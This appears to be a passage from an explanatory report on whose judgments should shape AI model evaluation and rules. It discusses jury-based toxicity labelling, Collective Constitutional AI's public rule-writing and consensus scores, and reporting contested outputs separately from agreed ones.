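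The verdict is least stable when an evaluation requires both labels. A reasonable bystander might call the reply tactless, while a reasonable person who had just lost a parent might call it cruel. In her separate opinion in the Harris case, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg asks about a reasonable person subjected to the conduct, which is closer to the bereaved person's view. Evaluators who borrow the legal test should ask raters how a reasonable person in the recipient's position would judge the reply.

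### Choosing whose views count

Every panel gives some people more influence than others, usually because of who happened to sign up. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets a developer choose explicitly who has influence. Its model learns to predict how each person in a dataset would label a new comment. The developer specifies traits such as race, gender and politics for twelve jury seats. The system then draws matching people from the dataset, predicts their scores and averages them. It repeats this with 100 juries and reports the median result.

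In this design, the written rule specifies who decides, and the label comes from the jurors' predicted opinions. The jurors are all third-party raters, and none of them has to read the comment.

The score runs from 0 to 4, and an average of 1 or more counts as toxic. Suppose wheelchair users would give 2 to a remark that calls one of them "inspiring" for buying groceries, and everyone else would give 0. A jury of 12 with two wheelchair users produces an average of 0.33, so the remark passes. With six, the average reaches 1 and the remark counts as toxic. The system can search for the smallest change of jurors that would reverse a verdict, which shows developers how much the verdict depends on who is on the jury. Developers can also reserve some seats for people a comment concerns.

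Gordon and colleagues analysed juries designed by 16 moderators of online communities. The juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the dataset's pool of raters. On average, their verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments, mostly comments that people disagreed about more than usual. Some of that difference probably came from the new model rather than the new jurors, and the researchers did not report a comparison with a jury that matched the original pool.

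The new model predicted individuals more accurately, with an average error of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for the standard classifier. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given only people's groups had an error of 0.81, so much of the gain came from learning how individuals differed from others in their group.

The design's main weakness is that a developer can choose a bad jury. Racist jurors would produce a racist classifier, and a company could leave out the people its product insults. Gordon and colleagues also warn that filling seats by group can encourage stereotypes, and that a company might blame the jury for decisions the company is responsible for. They recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting outsiders try different ones. This would expose an unfair jury but would not force the company to change it.

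### Letting the public help write the rules

People can also influence a policy before anyone applies it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project first announced in 2023. The participants were 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They proposed rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. They gave opinions about how a chatbot should behave and did not report having been hurt by one.

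After the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable proposals, 275 of the 1,127 statements remained. Software sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

consensus score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

Suppose group A has 700 people and group B has 300. If 95% of A and 20% of B support a rule, almost three-quarters of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.19 (0.95 × 0.20). The cutoff was about 0.72, so a rule needed roughly 85% support in each group, or more in one to make up for less in the other.

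The researchers turned the selected statements into a constitution and trained a model on it. They trained a second model in the same way on Anthropic's own constitution. About half of the ideas in the two documents overlapped, but the public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well in language and mathematics. Paid raters saw little difference in how helpful or harmless the two models were.

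These results don't show that the model followed the public's rules. Huang and colleagues had no direct test of this, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between rules. *C3AI* (2025) also notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow specific principles.

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) comes closer to a test. It selects raters to resemble US adults, trains models on their preferences, and asks each model 40 questions about each of the public constitution's 75 clauses. An LLM judge then ranks the answers. The ranking can show which model follows a clause best, but even that model may follow it badly.

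*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the public process is still a kind of majority rule. The consensus score protects a large group with distinct views but does little for a small one. If wheelchair users make up 2% of each voting group and all of them reject a rule that everyone else supports, the rule still scores 0.96.

Companies also decide what to do with the public's views. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with its Model Spec, and adopted some changes where they did not. US agencies similarly invite public comments on proposed rules but make the final decision themselves. *DOCKET* (2026), which analyses 42.3 million such comments, found that when agencies rewrite a provision, they adopt commenters' wording 11% to 26% of the time.

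*DOCKET* also tested whether language models could comment in the public's place. The models mostly repeated points that government and industry had made and rarely raised points made by unions, advocates or individuals, even when told to adopt a persona. A company that replaced a public vote with simulated citizens would probably miss the views of many of the people it most needed to hear from.

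### Reporting agreed and contested cases separately

Evaluators can also avoid forcing every output into one label. Lin and colleagues had their three experts score another 712 replies, and all three agreed on only 364 (51%). They require an LLM judge to match the experts on those 364, but only to give a plausible verdict on the rest.

On pairs of unanimously scored replies, the judge matched the experts 78% of the time, compared with 58% for the best of nine other methods. Nobody measured how often the judge's verdicts on contested replies were reasonable, and the researchers discuss only two examples, so poor verdicts on those replies could go unnoticed.

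One of the two examples also suggests that experts can overlook a serious fault in a contested reply. The chatbot gave a diagnosis and discouraged the user from seeing a doctor. All three experts gave the reply a passing or good score, and only the LLM judge flagged it. Evaluators should therefore apply the written policy to contested outputs too, and report the result beside the share of people who objected.

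For the invented chatbots A and B, whose replies five raters judged, separate reporting would look like this.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| All five raters objected | 1% | 4% |
| Raters disagreed | 29% | 16% |
| No rater objected | 70% | 80% |

Chatbot B produces more replies that everyone condemns, while chatbot A produces more that divide people. But the number of divisive replies grows with the number of raters, because a larger panel is more likely to include both people who object and people who don't. Evaluators who compare two systems this way therefore need panels of the same size.

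*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking the rules themselves as settled, contested or underdetermined, and revising them through continuing public participation. In the paper's computer simulations, the process still worked when half of the citizens had bad intentions, provided that three-quarters of the people in the deciding body meant well. Nobody has yet shown that a real deciding body would meet that condition. Marking a rule as contested also doesn't determine what a chatbot should do when the rule applies, so the developer still needs a default.
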